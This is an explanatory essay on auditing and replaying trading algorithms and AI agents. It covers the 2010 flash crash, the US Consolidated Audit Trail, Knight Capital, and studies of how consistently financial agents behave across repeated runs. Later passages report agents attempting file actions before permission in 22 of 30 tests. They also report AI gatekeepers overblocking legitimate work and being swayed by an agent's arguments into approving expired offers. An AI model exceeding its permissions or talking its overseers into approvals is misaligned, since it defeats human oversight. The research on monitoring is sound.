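Trading programs and AI agents are hard to replay for different reasons. A conventional trading algorithm is fixed code, so it will send the same orders again if somebody has saved the code and all its inputs. But it may act thousands of times a second, too fast for a person to step in. An agent built on a language model is usually slow enough for a person to step in, but it may take different steps on each run.

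### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of moments earlier.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and its counterpart for futures published their staffs' joint account on 30 September, 147 days later. It traced the fall to a large investor's program that sold 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program had no limit on price or time and followed one rule:

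contracts to sell = 0.09 × contracts that the whole market traded in the previous minute

For every 10,000 contracts the market traded in a minute, the program aimed to sell 900. High-frequency traders then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster while prices were collapsing. An order record shows that the selling sped up, but an investigator has to get the rule behind it from the firm that set it.

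The account took so long partly because no US regulator had a single record of orders across all markets. Brokers supplied lists of completed trades on request, but these lists left out every order that a trader had changed or cancelled. Separate audit trails covered shares and options. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining these sources as slow and prone to error. The formats differed, and some sources shared no identifier that an investigator could use to follow an order from one to the next.

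The account was also incomplete. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, so that other traders think many people want to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though experts still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of intent, but prosecutors had better evidence in his emails about the software he wanted.

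### What the Consolidated Audit Trail records

The SEC proposed a single audit trail for all US stock and options markets on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in 2016, but the system was not complete until July 2024.

Brokers and exchanges report every step in the life of an order. In this invented example, a broker's algorithm splits an order between two exchanges:

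| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | The broker receives an order to buy 1,000 shares at up to $20.00 |
| 10:00:00.004 | The broker sends 600 to exchange A and 400 to exchange B |
| 10:00:00.006 | Exchange A fills all 600 at $19.98 |
| 10:00:00.009 | The broker cancels the 400 at exchange B |

Each event has its own identifier, and the system links the events into one chain. A regulator can see that the broker cancelled the second part three milliseconds after the first part went through. The chain doesn't show whether the algorithm reacted to a price, reached a risk limit or was never meant to buy on exchange B.

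Even establishing the sequence of events requires accurate clocks. US brokers must keep theirs within 50 milliseconds of official time. Suppose broker X, whose clock is 50 milliseconds fast, sends an order at 10:00:00.000 and stamps it .050. Broker Y, whose clock is 50 milliseconds slow, sends one at .080 and stamps it .030. The records then show Y acting first, although X did. An exchange's log can show which order arrived there first, but not which broker sent its order first.

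Brokers and exchanges must report to the CAT by 8 a.m. on the day after a trade, and regulators must have the corrected and linked data by 8 a.m. on the sixth day. This would have removed much of the data-gathering that delayed the 2010 account. But the CAT does not cover futures, so it would still not contain the 75,000 contracts that account began with. Since January 2026 it also no longer has to hold customers' names, so regulators must request them from brokers.

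### How long the records last

Under the 2016 plan, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was expected to receive about 14.6 trillion records a year, but by 2024 it was receiving 154 trillion events. The original cost estimate was $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million, and the budget for 2026 is about $156 million. Part of the response was to keep data for less time. The original plan required six years, but the SEC allowed deletion after five years in September 2025 and reduced the period to three in 2026.

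| Record | Minimum retention |
|---|---|
| CAT data | Three years, but six months for options market makers' quotes |
| US brokers' order records and business messages | Three years |
| US brokers' main ledgers | Six years |
| Order records of EU investment firms and trading venues | Five years |

*The CAT's New Diet*, a summary by the law firm Katten, puts the savings from the latest storage changes at $23.5 million to $32 million a year, roughly 15 to 20 percent of the 2026 budget. But regulators lose evidence of misconduct that nobody suspected within three years. They can preserve data once they open an investigation, but a case that starts as late as the one against Sarao would begin after the data had been deleted. Three years is still six times the minimum retention period that the EU's AI Act sets for the logs of high-risk systems.

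On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. According to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information as now, and the SEC would pay for the CAT with money appropriated by Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* adds that brokers and exchanges would have to keep their own records of what they reported for at least three years, and that current reporting continues in the meantime. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 25 January 2027.

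The EU has no single database of orders like the CAT. National regulators request order records from trading venues and firms, which must keep them for five years. High-frequency trading firms in the EU must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time, a limit 500 times tighter than the one for US brokers. EU order records also identify the algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that carried it out. Firms must record who made and approved each material change to their trading software, and regulators can demand a description of the trading strategy.

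With these records, an investigator can identify the algorithm and version that sent an order. To find out why the algorithm sent it, the investigator would have to replay that version with the same settings and open positions, and with the market data exactly as it arrived. Firms that keep all of this can test which price triggered the order.

It is much harder to test what would have happened if the algorithm had acted differently. In the hypothetical debt case, an expert could rerun the assistant with a different account statement because the rest of the file would stay the same. In a market, other traders respond to each order. If the 2010 program had sold half as much, the high-frequency traders would have acted differently, and the recorded prices would no longer apply. A simulation can estimate their reactions, but it is less reliable than a replay.

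### IBM's replays of financial agents

An agent has no fixed rule that an investigator can request. In the IBM study *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) tested how much of an agent's behaviour repeats when it receives the same case several times.

The agents worked on two synthetic tasks with 50 cases each. In compliance triage, they reviewed a suspicious transaction and chose to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate further. They could check a sanctions list, look up the customer and calculate a risk score. In data operations, they dealt with a faulty record, such as a negative trade price, and chose to fix it, escalate it or quarantine it. They could retrieve reference data and earlier fixes, test a repair, apply it or call a person. All of these actions were simulated.

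The study covers 2,957 runs and twelve combinations of model and task. Models on the researcher's own computer ran each case eight times, and models on a vendor's servers ran it three times. Two runs can match at several levels:

| What has to match | A difference it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Final decision | The agent escalates a case it previously dismissed |
| Set of tools used | Only one run checks the sanctions list |
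| Tools in order, with repeats | One run looks up the customer twice |
| Tools in order, with arguments | The agent looks up a different customer |
| Tools in order, with arguments and results | The same request returns different data |

If two runs used the same tools in the same order, they also used the same set of tools. They may still have reached different decisions, so a tester has to compare the decisions separately. The logs allowed comparisons only on the first three levels. These are the percentages of cases on which every run agreed, for the models that used tools:

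| Model | Runs per case | Compliance: decision | Tool set | Tool order | Data: decision | Tool set | Tool order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86 | 100 | 92 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68 | 88 | 66 | 94 | 76 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68 | 59 | 41 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82 | 100 | 44 | 84 | 56 | 26 |
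| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72 | 98 | 44 | 64 | 36 | 20 |

In data operations, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in every run on 84 percent of cases, but made the same tool calls in the same order on only 26 percent. Many of these differences may be harmless, since the order of two lookups rarely matters, but others could be important. When Sonnet 4 received the negative trade price, all three runs ended in quarantine, but only the first called the tool that alerts a person. A bank that compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

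Conversely, on three compliance cases, GPT-OSS used the same tools in the same order every time but did not always reach the same decision. The twelfth combination, a Granite model without tools, scored 100 percent on everything because its list of tool calls was always empty.

### Why the number of runs matters

These scores depend on how often the tester runs each case. If an agent gives one answer with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, and the runs are independent, the chance that k runs all agree is

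pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.9, the probability that all runs agree is 0.729 + 0.001 = 0.73 for three runs and about 0.43 for eight. The agent is equally variable in both tests, but eight runs give it more chances to differ.

GPT-OSS and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 84 percent for their decisions in data operations, GPT-OSS over eight runs and Sonnet over three. If every case were equally uncertain, GPT-OSS would have to give its usual answer about 98 percent of the time to reach that score, and Sonnet only about 94 percent. A bank comparing two agents should therefore run both the same number of times.

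When a decision changed, the software also rewrote the log and replaced the tools' results with empty lists, so the evidence was missing where a reviewer would need it. If the software could not find a valid decision in an agent's answer, it entered a default, which was "quarantine" in data operations. Nobody can tell these defaults from real decisions, so some of the agreement may come from the software, possibly including the agreement on the negative trade price.

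The logs also recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the requests had not set one, so those models ran at the vendor's default. This may explain part of their variation. A log should record the settings the software sent rather than the ones its developer intended. All the models are also old; Anthropic released both Claude models in May 2025.

### Newer models and missing records

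Khatchadourian's follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), includes newer models and more complete logs. On 23 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran 50 compliance and 50 data cases three times. Of the 600 runs, 570 were usable. *DFAH-Bench* measures the share of runs that match the most common result, so two matches out of three count as 67 percent. The earlier study counted such a case as a failure, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable.

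| What has to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1 | 94.2 |
| Tools in order | 69.4 | 66.9 |
| Tools in order, with arguments and results | 51.5 | 45.0 |

In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated in all three runs. But in the first run, it searched for earlier fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing. In the other two, it found an entry recording 50 similar cases that had ended in escalation. The first decision therefore had less evidence behind it, which is visible only in the arguments and results of the tool calls.

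Exact matching also exaggerates the differences by counting a reworded message to a colleague as a new path. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, suggest comparing only the properties that later steps use. They write about software development, but a bank could likewise decide in advance that, for example, the customer's identity and the sanctions result must match while the wording may vary.

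Developers can also remove variation from some tasks. In a separate test, two small models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, had to use the same four tools in every case. The runs matched in full in every group with usable records. If the law requires certain checks, a bank can have ordinary software run them in a fixed order instead of letting the agent choose.

Logs can also agree perfectly when all of them are incomplete. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the logs of 48 runs in which the agents had behaved consistently. The agreement score remained perfect because every log now had the same gap. A check for required tools found the gap in only 24 runs, because the missing call was optional in the rest. Comparing each log with a second one, which the software wrote as each tool finished, revealed the gap in all 48.

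One agent also made the same mistake in all three runs. It reported a difference of 2,000 cents as needing investigation, although the rule required it to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more.

### Whether an auditor can find the evidence

A complete log is of little use if nobody can find the relevant entry. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable Before Profitable* with the system QuantHarness. Its agents turn a written request for a trading strategy into a program and test the program on past prices. The system saves each stage's result with links to the supporting evidence, and checks each transition before the next stage can begin.

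An auditor searched 44 of these records for particular pieces of evidence and had to return the exact location and the matching hash. It had the same number of lookups whichever version of a record it received:

| What the auditor received | Evidence found | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files organised by stage and linked | 100.0% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files, unorganised | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
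| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The unorganised files contained everything the auditor needed, so the difference came from how hard the information was to find. A court that saves prompts, outputs and case documents in separate folders could have the same trouble years later, even if it has lost nothing. The court should link these records to the decision when it saves them.

The perfect score has limits. The auditor was a language model with a fixed number of lookups, and a patient human expert might have recovered more from the unorganised files. The designers also tested their own format. The replay repeated the technical tests but reused the model's saved verdict on each strategy, then checked whether the system would again accept or reject the same program. This method, known as record-and-replay, can't show whether the model would give the same verdict twice.

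### What regulators have said about agents' logs

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the SEC supervises, regulates US brokers. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that an AI agent's many steps can make its results difficult to trace or explain. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it says monitoring may include storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version a firm used and when.

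FINRA returned to the subject in January 2026 in a post by Greg Ruppert, a senior official, who also asked firms to describe how they were using agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) summarises FINRA's concern that agents' behaviour may be hard to reconstruct after an incident. The OCC's non-binding November framework addresses the same problem for banks.

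Firms therefore have clear duties for some parts of an agent's work and mostly suggestions for the rest. If an agent places an order for shares, the broker must report the order to the CAT and keep a record of it for three years. No rule expressly requires the broker to keep the searches that led the agent to place the order. Some may count as business messages, and a firm would be unwise to delete the others while this is unsettled.

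Regulators agree less about logging than *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) implies. It reports that they are converging on automatic, tamper-evident logs that are complete enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. China's national computer emergency team comes close to this by recommending a complete log for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. But FINRA only suggests logs, and the AI Act does not list what most high-risk systems must record.

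Ordinary logs may not satisfy even existing rules. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which draws on practical experience in regulated finance, reports that most agent software kept logs that were good enough for fixing bugs. But without extra work, none of the software produced a record that a lender could use to give specific reasons for refusing credit. If several agents work together, the paper recommends recording the messages between them, because these show which document contributed which factor to the result.

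### What still works at high speed

Courts and trading firms both need to know exactly which software was running. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers, and a new type of order activated an old, unused function on the eighth. Staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the other seven servers. The firm's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. An automatic comparison of the code hashes on all eight servers would have shown the difference before the market opened.

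Human review of each output does not carry over from courts to automated trading. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's software sent more than four million orders, or about 1,500 a second, which is too fast for anyone to review each one. People have to do the review earlier, when they set the limits that the software will apply to every order, such as a maximum size, a price range and a total loss at which trading stops. This review can be structured, with evidence and a recorded reason for each limit. A court's requirement that a judge form a provisional view first has no equivalent here, because nobody makes a separate decision about each order.

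For the same reason, a party can't use its right to contest an output before it takes effect. Appeal is also a weaker remedy. Exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks and let the others stand, because people who had traded in good faith needed to rely on their trades. When an action can't be reversed, a good record mostly helps to decide who pays for the loss and to prevent it from happening again.

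### Stopping an agent before it acts

Most agents do not work in milliseconds, so a firm can pause them at important steps. Mandl and colleagues argue that an action may need a check beforehand if nobody can reverse it or make up for it later. An agent could look up accounts and draft messages freely, change data if the software saves the previous version, and wait for approval before sending a payment. In QuantHarness, for example, agents tried to create files before they had permission in 22 of 30 tests, and the system blocked every attempt.

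The evidence for having another AI system give the approval is discouraging. In *DFAH-Bench*, two AI gatekeepers judged 108 invented banking requests three times each. One was more consistent across repeats, but its verdicts matched the bank's rules only 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.6 percent for the other. The more consistent gatekeeper also approved a third of the requests that lacked necessary evidence.

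The same gatekeeper judged a referral offer that had an expiry date. The gatekeeper approved all 40 requests when the file did not show the current date. When the file showed that the offer had expired, it approved 18 of 20 requests with the agent's reasons included, but only 1 of 20 with them removed. Removing the reasons also shortened the file, so they may not explain the whole difference. But it would still be prudent to show an approver, human or machine, the evidence before the agent's argument, much as a second reader in court should not see the first reader's conclusion.

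Ordinary software could have rejected all 40 requests that lacked a date by checking whether the field was empty. Such checks are also easy to replay. They can't determine whether a customer's story makes sense, so a person still has to decide unclear cases that involve irreversible actions.

More checks also stop legitimate work. In a simulated bank, agents completed 121 of 270 attempts when software checked only the form of their actions. With the two AI gatekeepers added, they completed 81 and 70. In many of the lost attempts, the gatekeeper never made a judgment because the file was too long for it, and the software blocked the action automatically. The log should therefore show whether a judgment or a technical limit stopped the agent, so that a firm doesn't count every blocked action as a danger avoided.

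Customers may not be able to use any of these records. The SEC's proposal would limit CAT data to regulatory staff, so an investor who suspects that an algorithm or an agent handled an order badly would have to get the evidence from the broker. Like the lender in the debt case, the investor needs to know which data the software used. The broker can provide this only if it kept more than the order.
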